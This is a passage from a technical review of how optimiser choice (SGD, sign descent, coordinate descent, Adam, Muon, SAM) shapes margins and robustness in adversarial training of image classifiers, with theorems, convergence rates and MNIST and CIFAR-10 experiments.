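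The same optimiser's bias can thus help or harm depending on the architecture, as with the diagonal linear network. The new activation suits data in which each class forms separate, nearly orthogonal clusters. On other data, the network might need many more examples to cover all the inputs in a class, because each neuron responds only to a narrow range of directions.

### Adversarial training of deep networks

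All these theorems about non-robust networks concern ordinary training. For adversarial training, Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a counterpart of the KKT result. If $\delta_i(\theta)$ is the perturbation that the attacker chooses for example $i$, gradient flow approaches the direction of a KKT point of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f\big(x_i+\delta_i(\theta);\theta\big)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

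They also showed that when gradient descent trains a deep linear network adversarially on linearly separable data, the product of its weight matrices approaches the maximum-margin classifier of the original data.

The result for non-linear networks needs a scale-invariant attack. Multiplying all the parameters by a positive number $a$ must leave the perturbation unchanged, so that $\delta_i(a\theta)=\delta_i(\theta)$. The attacked score is then homogeneous, just like the ordinary one:

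$$f\big(x_i+\delta_i(a\theta);a\theta\big)=a^L f\big(x_i+\delta_i(\theta);\theta\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method meets this condition because scaling the parameters changes the length of the loss gradient but not the signs of its entries. PGD and the fast gradient method, an ℓ2 attack that takes one step of fixed length along the gradient, also meet it. An attack that moved the input by a fixed multiple of the raw gradient would not, because its perturbations would shrink to zero with the loss.

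The theorem's constraints involve only the perturbations that the training attack finds, so a network trained against a weak one-step attack can satisfy them and still fail under a stronger one. Even with an attack that always finds the worst perturbation, the constraints require only that the network classify the training points correctly up to the training radius, which the proof already assumes happens at some point in training. The implicit bias determines which of the networks that meet this requirement training approaches, but no general theorem connects that choice to robustness against larger perturbations or on new data.

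In the 100-point example, adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks excludes the averaging network once the radius exceeds 0.10. At a radius of 0.05, the attack lowers that network's score to 0.5 and the thresholded network's score to 0.9. Relative to the squared parameter norm, the averaging network's robust margin is still nearly nine times the thresholded network's. Adversarial training with a small radius may therefore do little to change which solution the optimiser is biased towards.

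*Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks* (2023) tried to connect this kind of bias to the number of examples. It extends the KKT theorem to networks whose weights and inputs are multi-channel tensors, and proves that in very deep networks of this type, the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm has weights of approximately low rank, which can be described with far fewer numbers. For a single-channel layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a rank of 10 reduces the size term in its bound on the robust generalisation gap from 262,144 to 10,240, and the number of examples that the bound requires falls roughly in proportion. However, the guarantee is only an upper bound, and the low-rank result applies to the global optimum, while training is only known to approach a KKT point.

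These results on adversarial training all use gradient flow and the ℓ2 norm of the parameters. There seems to be no published theorem for adversarial training of deep networks with steepest descent in another norm. The general theorems in *Flavors of Margin* cover ordinary training, as do more recent results such as *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026).

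Part of the extension is straightforward if the attacker always finds the worst perturbation, because the worst-case score is then homogeneous of the same order as the ordinary score. The proof above that the soft margin rises relies mainly on this property, so coordinate descent and sign descent should also raise the worst-case parameter margin, each in its own norm, once the network fits the attacked data.

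That would still not make coordinate descent the right choice against ℓ∞ attacks on a network. In the 100-point example with an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.005, the averaging network's worst-case margin in coordinate descent's norm is about 76 times the thresholded network's. Yet it withstands ℓ∞ attacks only up to a radius of 0.01, compared with 0.50 for the thresholded network.

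## How quickly does the bias appear, and do Adam and Muon share it?

The theorems on implicit bias describe the limit of infinitely many training steps, and a real run may stop long before it gets close to that limit. Gradient descent with fixed step sizes approaches its limit extremely slowly. Methods that enlarge their steps as the loss falls are much faster, and Adam does something similar. However, Adam's bias in a linear model is suited to defending against ℓ1 attacks, and no widely used optimiser has the bias that, according to the linear theory, is best for defending against ℓ∞ attacks.

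### Gradient descent with fixed steps

When gradient descent trains a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, the distance between the direction of its weights after $t$ steps and the limiting direction shrinks like

$$\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t}.$$

Feng and Paudice proved this for the logistic loss and any constant step size. Ignoring constants, the expression is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. The rate cannot be improved in general, because gradient descent converges at exactly this rate on the two training points $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ at radius $\tfrac14$.

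Convergence is slow on those two points because the gradient is proportional to the loss, so the steps shrink as the classifier improves. The first weight grows like $4\ln t$ and the second like $4\ln\ln t$, so the ratio of the second to the first falls towards zero only as fast as $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. With a step size of 1, the classifier withstands an attack of size about 0.44 after 1,000 steps and 0.46 after a million, while the limit is 0.5. Much of the improvement therefore comes early, and the rest is extremely slow. Coordinate descent, the matched optimiser, is at the limiting direction $(1,0)$ from its first step on these data.

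For any attack radius $\varepsilon$ below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps $T$, Feng and Paudice constructed a dataset on which the worst-case loss after $T$ steps of gradient descent is still above a positive constant that depends only on $\varepsilon$, whatever the step size. The dataset is a single example with one input of size 2 and $16T^4$ inputs of size $1/(4T^2)$. The best classifier ignores the small inputs because they are smaller than the attack radius. Gradient descent gives each of them a little weight in its first step, the attack then reverses the gradient, and the weights keep jumping back and forth across zero.

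Each of these weights is tiny, but there are so many that their ℓ1 norm is large. When the step size $\eta$ is large, the big input adds at most $4\eta T$ to the attacked score within $T$ steps, while the small inputs together subtract at least $\eta\varepsilon T^2/2$. Small steps avoid this problem, but then the weight on the big input grows too little within $T$ steps. Coordinate descent would do well here because it would change only the weight on the big input.

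This is a rather extreme worst case, since the example needs 16 trillion inputs for $T=1{,}000$. On any fixed separable dataset, the worst-case loss goes to zero, roughly like $1/t$. But the result rules out a remedy that works in ordinary training, where, as Feng and Paudice note, a step size proportional to $T$ can bring the loss down to about $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps. Under ℓ∞ attacks, no choice of constant step size can guarantee such a rate for all robustly separable data.

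Large steps also behave differently when networks are trained adversarially. Feng and Paudice trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. Classical theory guarantees a falling loss only while the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$. In ordinary training the sharpness usually rose to about that value and stayed near it, whereas in adversarial training it rose at first and then oscillated with a downward trend. Small random perturbations of the training data did not have this effect, so it seems to come from the attack. These sharpness measurements don't show which margin training enlarges.

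### Faster margin maximisation

Dividing each step by the current loss counteracts the shrinking of the steps. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, proved that adversarial training then converges far faster. For gradient descent under an ℓs attack with $1<s\le2$, the robust margin comes within a constant times $(\log n)/T$ of its maximum after $T$ steps on $n$ examples, ignoring the dependence on dimension. The best earlier rate for attacks other than ℓ2 was of order $1/\log T$.

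With very small steps, the rescaled method follows the same path as ordinary gradient descent, but faster. For the two training points at $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, with the exponential loss and a step size of 1, the ratio of the second weight to the first tends to zero. Its approximate values are as follows.

| Steps | Fixed step size | Step size divided by the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.065 |
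| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.010 |
| 1 million | 0.21 | 0.0002 |

Wang and colleagues made the margin converge even faster by using Nesterov acceleration, which computes the gradient at a point extrapolated from earlier steps, and steps that grow in proportion to $t$. The margin's shortfall is then of order $1/T^2$ for $1<s\le2$ and $1/T$ for larger finite $s$. These guarantees require the attack's radius to be at most half of what the classifier with the largest ℓ2-margin withstands on the training set, or at most a third with acceleration.

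Their proofs treat training as a game. One player chooses the weights, another decides how much each training example counts, and a separate player for each example chooses that example's perturbation. Each player follows a rule with small regret, meaning it does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the average regret of all the players goes to zero, the robust margin goes to its maximum at the same rate. Wang and colleagues showed that the weight player's moves add up to exactly the weights the optimiser would produce.

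The theorems leave out $s=\infty$, the attack that matters most in practice. For $1<s\le2$, the proof without acceleration relies on the set of allowed perturbations having a curved surface, so that a small change in the weights moves the worst perturbation only slightly. The ℓ∞ set is a cube, so the worst perturbation jumps from one corner to another when a weight changes sign. Feng and Paudice likewise note that the analysis does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks.

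The omission may matter less than it seems. With 3,072 inputs, an ℓ100 attack with an 8.4% larger radius includes every change that an ℓ∞ attack can make. The theorem for accelerated training covers ℓ100, so ℓ100 would be a useful substitute for ℓ∞ as long as the constants hidden in the bound don't grow quickly with $s$. The table also shows rescaled steps working well under an ℓ∞ attack, although one easy example doesn't prove that they do so in general.

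A matched optimiser reaches the same solution without adversarial examples, so faster methods for ordinary training are also relevant. For such training, Wang and colleagues proved a $1/T$ rate for steepest descent in norms whose square is strongly convex. This condition excludes the ℓ1 norm of coordinate descent and the ℓ∞ norm of sign descent, for which the general guarantee is only about $1/\sqrt T$. They also analysed mirror descent, which transforms the weights, takes the gradient step on the transformed weights and transforms the result back. One version favours weights with a small ℓq norm, for any $q$ above 1 and up to 2.

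With $q$ close to 1, this version is nearly matched to ℓ∞ attacks. Unlike coordinate descent, it changes all the weights at once, and each step takes about as long as a step of gradient descent. However, the bound contains a factor of $1/(q-1)$, so $q=1.1$ can take up to ten times as many steps as $q=2$. For linear models, a dedicated solver is again an alternative. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* uses the convexity of the linear problem to achieve much faster convergence than methods designed for deep learning.

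### Adam as sign descent

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\kappa}.$$

The stability constant $\kappa$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. If $\kappa$ is negligible and the gradient changes slowly, then $m\approx g$ and $\sqrt v\approx|g|$, so Adam is approximately sign descent, moving each weight by about $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Its steps therefore don't shrink with the gradient, which is why its bias can appear faster than that of gradient descent.

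*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* proves that Adam approaches the largest ℓ1-margin, as sign descent does, for linear models with $\kappa=0$, gradients from the whole training set and step sizes that decay like $t^{-a}$ with $0<a\le1$. For $a<\tfrac23$, the margin falls short of the largest by at most order $t^{-a/2}$. With $a=\tfrac12$, that is about 0.03 after a million steps, ignoring constants. If the step size decays like $1/t$, the guarantee weakens to $1/\log t$, because the steps add up to a distance of only about $\log t$.

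Once the gradients are much smaller than the stability constant $\kappa$, Adam's denominator is practically constant and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum, which favours a large ℓ2-margin. So in the limit of infinitely many steps, Adam with $\kappa>0$ does not have the bias of sign descent. In simulations with 50 examples in 50 dimensions, however, there was no visible difference between $\kappa=0$ and $\kappa=10^{-8}$ after a million steps. In both cases the ℓ1-margin approached its maximum and the ℓ2-margin did not.

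In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis and colleagues observed both stages in one run. They trained two-layer networks, starting from small weights, to tell two MNIST digits apart. After the network had fitted the training set, Adam with its default settings at first behaved like sign descent and raised the margin measured in the ℓ∞ norm of the parameters. That margin began to fall, and the ℓ2 margin slowly rose, only once the loss was below $10^{-7}$, long after training and test accuracy had settled. Sign descent therefore describes Adam better in a run of normal length.

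One could also reduce $\kappa$ during training. For a smoothed version of sign descent on linear models, *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) proves that the speed of this reduction determines the limiting classifier, within a continuous family that ranges from the direction of gradient descent to that of sign descent. The theorem doesn't cover Adam itself.

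### The learning-rate schedule

In deep networks, Adam can depart from sign descent even without a stability constant. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied homogeneous networks of order $L$ with a step size proportional to $t^\alpha$, where $\alpha=0$ is a constant step size and negative values mean decay. They assumed very small steps, a training loss that goes to zero, and a parameter margin that stays above some positive value. Three regimes emerged, which they named after how far the parameters can move:

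| Order $L$ | Slow | Intermediate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear model) | α below 0 | 0 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 2 | below −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | above 0 |
| 3 | below −0.67 | −0.67 to −0.17 | above −0.17 |
| 10 | below −0.9 | −0.9 to −0.4 | above −0.4 |

Adam has the bias of sign descent with slow schedules if the network is smooth and the direction of the parameters converges. It also has this bias with intermediate schedules, provided the direction of the gradient converges to one with no zero entries. No single norm describes Adam's bias with fast schedules, which include a constant step size for networks of order 3 or more.

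The reason is that an old squared gradient in $v$ fades by a factor of only $\beta_2$ per step, so $\sqrt v$ can't shrink faster than $\beta_2^{t/2}$. If the gradients shrink faster, the steps become small and progress slows. Under a fast schedule the loss ends up falling at about the rate $\beta_2^{t/2}$, almost regardless of the step size. For $\beta_2=0.999$, the loss then falls tenfold every 4,600 steps and by a factor of $10^8$ in about 37,000 steps, which gives a rough idea of how soon a stability constant of $10^{-8}$ could begin to matter.

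Under these conditions, gradients from early in training still dominate $v$, and the relative sizes of its entries stop changing. Adam then acts like gradient descent with a separate fixed learning rate for each parameter. If $v_j\approx\beta_2^t\,\omega_j$, Adam approaches a KKT point for the weighted norm $\sum_j\sqrt{\omega_j}\,\theta_j^2$. The weights $\omega_j$ depend on the whole run, including its starting point.

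Gronich and Vardi showed how strong this dependence can be in a deep linear network with one neuron per hidden layer. On a dataset of two points, changing only the starting parameters could move the final direction anywhere in a large region, so no fixed measure of size, except a constant, can explain all of these runs. For linear networks of any width, they ruled out every convex measure, including all squared norms.

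They tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks trained to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 MNIST images. The slow schedule, $t^{-0.7}$, reached the largest margin in sign descent's norm. The fast schedules, $t^{-0.1}$ and a constant step size, had small, shrinking margins, and the intermediate schedules had margins in between. Setting the constant $\kappa$ to $10^{-8}$ lowered this margin late in training for the schedules with stronger decay, but the order of the three regimes stayed the same for up to a million steps.

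Treating Adam as sign descent is a good approximation for linear models with decaying step sizes. For a deep network with a constant step size, the approximation may hold for part of a run, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to hold at the end.

### Small batches and momentum

Practical training computes each gradient from a small batch, which affects sign-based methods more than SGD. An SGD step is proportional to the gradient, so the small steps in one pass through the data add up to roughly one step along the full gradient. SGD therefore keeps its bias towards a large ℓ2-margin if the step size is small enough. Sign descent discards the size of each batch's gradient before the steps are added up, so its steps need not add up in this way.

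Li and colleagues, in their work on mini-batches, gave an example in which this prevents sign descent from ever classifying all the data correctly. The data are two points, $(1,-a)$ and $(-a,1)$, each already multiplied by its label as before, with $a$ between 0 and 1. With the whole training set, the first gradient is proportional to $(1,1)$, and sign descent classifies both points correctly after one step. With one point at a time, sign descent adds a multiple of $(1,-1)$ when it sees the first point and of $(-1,1)$ when it sees the second. Starting from zero, the weights therefore always have the form $s(1,-1)$. The scores are then $s(1+a)$ and $-s(1+a)$, so at least one point is always misclassified or on the boundary, whatever the step sizes.

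Momentum helps because it averages the gradients before the method takes signs. In this example, a long average of $(1,-a)$ and $(-a,1)$ has two positive entries, and the sign step is again $(1,1)$. The guarantee that Li and colleagues proved asks for a great deal of averaging. With $B$ batches per pass, a largest possible margin $\gamma$ in the method's norm, and inputs whose ℓ1 norm is at most $R$, the method reaches a margin of at least

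$$\gamma-2(1-\beta_1)\,B(B^2-1)\,R$$

in the limit, as long as this is positive. With ten batches, that requires $\beta_1$ to be about 0.999 even for the largest margin that their assumptions allow.

Their simulations were less demanding. They ran normalised gradient descent on 200 examples in ten batches. It failed to converge to the maximum-margin classifier without momentum, came closer with $\beta_1=0.5$, and converged with $\beta_1=0.99$. The common setting of 0.9 lies between those two values.

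Training on one example at a time without momentum can favour something other than a margin. Li and colleagues proved this for data in which each class has its own input coordinate. The limiting classifier depended on the number of examples in each class, not on their distance from the boundary. Most theorems on margins assume full batches, so an optimiser's bias at a given batch size can be quite different from its bias in theory.

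### Muon and Shampoo

Muon and Shampoo are both close to spectral descent, which is steepest descent under a norm based on the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix. The general theorems on steepest descent therefore predict that both are biased towards a large spectral margin, which is the smallest score relative to that singular value.

Tsilivis and colleagues tested the prediction on two MNIST digits with a two-layer network whose second layer stayed fixed. Without momentum in any of the three optimisers, Shampoo reached a larger spectral margin than Adam or gradient descent. Batch size also matters. Li and colleagues pointed out that spectral descent on single examples is the same as normalised gradient descent for a linear classifier, because the gradient from one example is a matrix with only one nonzero singular value. Muon needs larger batches or momentum to behave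 differently from normalised gradient descent.

The spectral norm is closely tied to ℓ2 attacks. A linear classifier with one row of weights has only one singular value, the ℓ2 norm of that row, so Muon has the same bias as gradient descent. In the network with a fixed second layer $u$, a change $\delta$ to the input changes the score by at most $\|u\|_2\,\sigma_{\max}\|\delta\|_2$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the first layer's largest singular value. A spectral margin of $\gamma_\sigma$ therefore keeps every training point at an ℓ2 distance of at least $\gamma_\sigma/\|u\|_2$ from the boundary. An ℓ∞ attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the spectral margin's protection against ℓ∞ attacks is weaker by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$.

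### Which attacks do these optimisers suit?

For a linear classifier with a single output, the matches are as follows.

| Optimiser | Idealised form | Norm kept small | Matched attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Muon, Shampoo | Spectral descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Adam, Lion | Sign descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
| None in wide use | Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |

In a linear model, Adam is a poor choice against ℓ∞ attacks. Like sign descent, it makes the weights as equal in size as the data allow, and an ℓ∞ attack does the most damage when weights are spread evenly. It is easy to assume the opposite because many papers use the name "ℓ∞-margin" for the ℓ1-margin that Adam maximises, and because ℓ∞ attacks themselves use sign steps on the input.

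In the earlier case of a single training example with one input of strength 1 and 511 inputs of strength 0.044, adversarial training at radius 0.04 raised the attack that gradient descent withstands from 0.085 to 0.35. Sign descent withstands only 0.046 with or without that training, because every input is still stronger than the attack, so every weight still gets the same sign and size. The training radius must exceed 0.044 before sign descent, too, keeps only the strong input. If Adam behaves like sign descent, switching from SGD to Adam takes a linear model further from the solution recommended for ℓ∞ attacks, and a small training radius may do nothing to correct it.

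Adam can also undo the benefit of a well-chosen architecture. In a diagonal linear network, where $w_j=a_j^2-b_j^2$, gradient descent is biased towards weights with a small ℓ1 norm, whereas sign descent is biased towards keeping the largest parameter small. The larger of $|a_j|$ and $|b_j|$ can be as small as $\sqrt{|w_j|}$ but no smaller, so sign descent keeps the largest weight small, as it does in the ordinary linear model. A diagonal network that gives SGD nearly the right bias for ℓ∞ attacks would therefore not do so for an optimiser that behaves like sign descent.

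## What happens in small neural networks when the optimiser is changed?

Sign descent is a poor choice against ℓ∞ attacks on a linear model. In small ReLU networks it gave higher accuracy under these attacks than gradient descent, but in convolutional networks gradient descent did better. The optimiser therefore affects the robustness of networks too, but the linear theory does not predict which optimiser to use. Part of the effect may arise early in training, before the network fits the data and its margin starts to grow.

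### Sign descent and gradient descent on MNIST

Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent because coordinate descent, the matched optimiser in the linear theory, was impractical for these networks. Of the other steepest descent methods, they found sign descent the easiest to train networks with. Their experiments can therefore show whether the choice of optimiser matters in a network, but not whether the matched optimiser helps.

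The first networks had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no bias terms, and learned to tell handwritten 2s from 7s. Each run trained on 100 random MNIST images, using all of them in every training step. Each setting had three runs, with different images and starting weights. The attack took ten PGD steps, each a fifth of the radius, which was enough to cross the allowed range from one side to the other.

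Without an attack, the two optimisers reached about the same test accuracy. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, both reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points more accurate on attacked test images, averaged over the three runs. The difference was also larger at $\varepsilon=0.3$ than without an attack.

Gradient descent also showed robust overfitting at $\varepsilon=0.2$, but sign descent did not. Rice and colleagues had seen this overfitting begin after the learning rate was cut. Here the learning rate was constant, so robust overfitting can occur without a cut.

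Three runs are weak evidence, because if the two optimisers were equally good, one would still come out ahead in all three a quarter of the time. Ten-step PGD can also miss the worst perturbation, so a stronger attack might change the measured difference.

The second set of experiments used a convolutional architecture from Mądry and colleagues. Under attack, gradient descent was more accurate than sign descent, and its lead grew with fewer training images and a larger radius. The two methods also differed visibly with 10,000 images and no attack, but Tsilivis and colleagues attributed this to sign descent becoming unstable near convergence, which a smaller learning rate would have prevented.

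The two sets of experiments differed in much more than the architecture:

| | ReLU networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 2 against 7 | All ten digits |
| Training images | 100 | Up to 10,000 |
| Bias terms | None | Yes |
| Starting weights | Scaled down 100-fold | Standard |
| Loss | Exponential | Cross-entropy |
| Learning rate, gradient descent | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate, sign descent | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
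| Better under attack | Sign descent | Gradient descent |

Any of these could have contributed to the reversal. The size of the starting weights is a plausible factor, because an optimiser's bias appears sooner when the weights are small.

Tsilivis and colleagues compared the two optimisers in convolutional networks at the first epoch in which the training loss reached 0.001. At large perturbation radii they used a threshold of 0.1, because the loss rarely fell much lower. A cross-entropy loss of 0.001 means that the network typically gives the right digit a probability of 99.9%, while a loss of 0.1 means about 90%. The optimisers differed most at the large radii, where the networks had fitted their data least closely. Margin growth after a perfect fit is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, which had already appeared by then.

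### Why might sign descent do better?

Tsilivis and colleagues did not claim to know why the optimisers ranked as they did. They pointed out that it is unclear how to compute the margin that matters under attack, even for a model that is linear in fixed non-linear features of the input. They expected the two optimisers to reach different solutions, but could not tell which would be more robust. To account for the reversal, they noted that rewriting a linear model as a diagonal network drastically changes the bias of gradient descent, and that a change of architecture could do the same here. This explains why the ranking from linear models need not carry over to networks, but not why either architecture produced the ranking it did.

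The large radius may have removed some of sign descent's disadvantage. In a linear model under an ℓ∞ attack, an input keeps a nonzero weight with either optimiser only if its average strength over the support vectors is at least $\varepsilon$. If the support vectors count equally and include as many 2s as 7s, a pixel's strength is half the difference between its average values in the two classes. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, only pixels whose averages differ by at least 0.4 would then keep a nonzero weight, so even sign descent would ignore much of the image. That would bring the two methods closer together, but it wouldn't put sign descent ahead.

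The equal learning rates are another possible cause. Sign steps stay the same length as the loss falls, whereas gradient steps shrink. In a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, which has 78,500 weights, each sign step at a learning rate of 0.00001 has a Euclidean length of 0.0028. A gradient step is that long only when the gradient has a norm of 280. After the same number of steps, sign descent may therefore have gone much further towards its limit than gradient descent, which could account for some of the 4.11 points. Comparing the ReLU networks at equal training loss, as in the convolutional experiments, would test this.

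The two methods may also learn different features. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied two-layer ReLU networks on data with two positive clusters and one negative cluster. In one of their simulations, the positive clusters have centres $(0.225, 0.3)$ and $(0.225,-0.3)$, and the negative cluster has centre $(-0.375,0)$. The first input is enough to separate the classes, but the second also helps, because only positive examples tend to have second inputs far from zero.

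For data of this kind, they proved that gradient descent with very small steps turns every neuron towards $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. The network then uses only the first input, and its decision boundary is the straight line $x_1=0$. Under sign descent, the neurons that push the output towards the positive class turn towards $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, and the others turn towards $(-1,0)$. This gives a bent boundary, $3x_1+|x_2|=0$.

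Vasudeva and colleagues were interested in ordinary accuracy and in shifts of the data distribution, not in attacks. But one can work out how far the nearest cluster centre lies from each boundary:

| Optimiser | Boundary | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $x_1=0$ | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Sign descent | $3x_1+\lvert x_2\rvert=0$ | **0.308** | **0.244** |

So sign descent can find the more robust network even against ℓ∞ attacks, but this depends on the data. If the positive centres move to $(0.4,\pm0.3)$ and the negative one to $(-0.5,0)$, gradient descent gives the larger ℓ∞ distance, 0.4 compared with 0.375 for sign descent.

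This may explain the MNIST result, but the explanation is rather speculative. The theorems assume unlimited data, a fixed second layer, a simplified loss and no adversarial training. They also cover only two inputs, both informative. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, many of which carry little information about the digit, and sign descent changes the weights of weak inputs as fast as those of strong ones.

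In this example, the difference between the optimisers appears at the first step. Every sign step moves the positive neurons along $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$. The explanation does not depend on what happens after the network has fitted the data.

### Switching optimisers once the data are fitted

Researchers can find out when an optimiser has its effect by changing it during training. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis and colleagues did this for ordinary training and ordinary accuracy. They labelled normally distributed data with a sparse teacher network, which had 64 hidden neurons that each used only three inputs. They then trained student networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on 250 examples and tested them on 20,000 new ones. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds and three sizes of starting weights.

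Coordinate descent favours parameters with a small ℓ1 norm, which here means few active neurons with few nonzero weights, as in the teacher. The team therefore expected coordinate descent to generalise best, followed by gradient descent and then sign descent. Each optimiser enlarged its own parameter margin once the network had fitted the data, and more of the coordinate descent runs generalised well. But the runs that generalised well did not always have larger margins in coordinate descent's norm.

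Tsilivis and colleagues also trained the network with gradient descent until it classified every training example correctly, and then switched optimisers. Switching to coordinate descent improved test accuracy only a little, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. Switching to sign descent left accuracy similar or slightly worse. They concluded that larger margins were probably not the only cause of the better generalisation, and that the early stage of training seemed to be important.

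The growth of the margin after fitting doesn't seem to be the whole cause, because it also matters which optimiser fitted the data. The switched runs used coordinate descent for the entire period in which the margin theorems apply, but they still missed most of its benefit.

However, switching optimisers never produced the larger margin whose effect the test was meant to measure. All the switched runs, including those that switched to coordinate descent, ended with a smaller margin in coordinate descent's norm than the runs that stayed with gradient descent. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees that coordinate descent raises this margin but not that it does so faster than gradient descent. Switching still gave slightly higher accuracy with a smaller margin, which counts somewhat against the view that a larger margin improves accuracy.

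The way the loss shrinks as the parameters grow may explain why a late switch has so little effect. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, making all the parameters ten times as large multiplies the scores by 100. If the scores are around 1 at the switch, the exponential loss on an example falls to $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent accurately. Even then, the parameters from before the switch would make up about a tenth of the final ones, unless later steps had cancelled them. In a linear model, the same growth requires a loss of only $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. Later training therefore has much more difficulty outweighing what the network learned before it fitted the data than it would in a linear model.

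Research on unbalanced classes has found a similar difference between early training and the limit. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports that giving some examples more weight in the loss does not change the solution that gradient descent eventually approaches, but can help if training stops before the bias towards that solution appears.

An explanation based on early training is compatible with one based on margins. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) describes how gradient descent on linear classifiers first oscillates while searching for an approximate maximum-margin direction, then converges. The optimiser could therefore influence the margin during the first stage, and switching optimisers after that stage would miss this effect.

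It is also uncertain whether the result would hold under adversarial attack. Robustness depends more directly than ordinary accuracy on distances to the decision boundary, and Lyu and Li's networks withstood larger perturbations when training continued long after they had fit the training data. Tsilivis and colleagues also suggest that an implicit bias late in training may contribute to robust overfitting, which would be another way this phase affects robustness.

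### An experiment that would separate the two causes

The same kind of switch, made in both directions, could settle the question for adversarial training. The experiment would train the ReLU networks adversarially with each optimiser until they classified every attacked training image correctly, then switch half of the runs to the other optimiser and continue all of them to the same training loss. If the whole advantage of about 4 points came from one phase, the gains over pure gradient descent would be as follows.

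| Until the data are fitted | Afterwards | Gain if the early phase matters | Gain if the late phase matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Gradient descent | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent | Sign descent | 0 | 4 |
| Sign descent | Gradient descent | 4 | 0 |
| Sign descent | Sign descent | 4 | 4 |

Results in between would mean that both phases contribute. The experiment would need more than three runs per row. If the difference between two rows varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, three runs would leave a standard error of 2.3 points, and 16 runs would reduce it to 1 point. The experiment would also have to record the margins, to check that the late optimiser changed them. It could test the suggestion about robust overfitting by switching from gradient descent to sign descent just before accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall.

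Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The closest study, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), points the other way. They switched between SGD and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. Each SAM step first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then applies the gradient found there to the original weights.

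For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, switching from SGD to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) for only the last one to five of 200 epochs gave about the same test error as using SAM throughout. Using SAM for the first 80% of training and then SGD gave substantially higher test error than using SAM throughout. Zhou and colleagues also trained networks on clean images with SGD and switched to adversarial training at epoch 180. The error under attack then dropped sharply, to about the level of networks trained adversarially from the beginning.

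These results show that the late phase of training can determine how robust a network is, but Zhou and colleagues changed the training objective. A network that fits clean images usually has a high loss on attacked ones, so switching to adversarial training immediately produces large gradients that move its weights elsewhere. Switching from gradient descent to sign descent leaves the loss close to zero, so it doesn't produce these large gradients.

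SAM also drives a network away from the solution that SGD has found. In a simplified model with the squared loss, Zhou and colleagues proved that SAM leaves a sharp minimum exponentially fast and then settles in a flatter part of the same valley. A steepest descent method with another norm doesn't do this if its steps shrink with the loss. The results of Zhou and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of the teacher-student test, and a late change of optimiser may work only if the new method makes the old solution unstable.

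Large networks provide some indirect evidence. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked a convolutional network over 100 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They counted an image as correct only if the network withstood every type of attack on it. After 10 to 15 epochs, accuracy was about 40% to 44% with Muon, 25% to 35% with SGD, and 30% to 38% with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. From epoch 40 on, Muon and SGD were both near 40%, and AdamW ended at about 36%.

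Muon's early lead over SGD disappeared, so a large difference in accuracy early in training does not always last. But two networks with the same accuracy can have learned different features. No run switched optimisers during training, so the curves can't show in which phase AdamW fell behind.

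## What happens in full-scale adversarial training with SGD, AdamW, Muon and SAM?

Experiments on large image classifiers have mostly found that SGD gives more robust networks than Adam or AdamW. Muon beat SGD on large convolutional networks in what seems to be the only published comparison, but the SGD networks in that comparison were several points less robust than SGD networks trained elsewhere with the same architecture. None of these experiments varied the number of training images, so they don't measure sample efficiency.

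### SGD and adaptive methods

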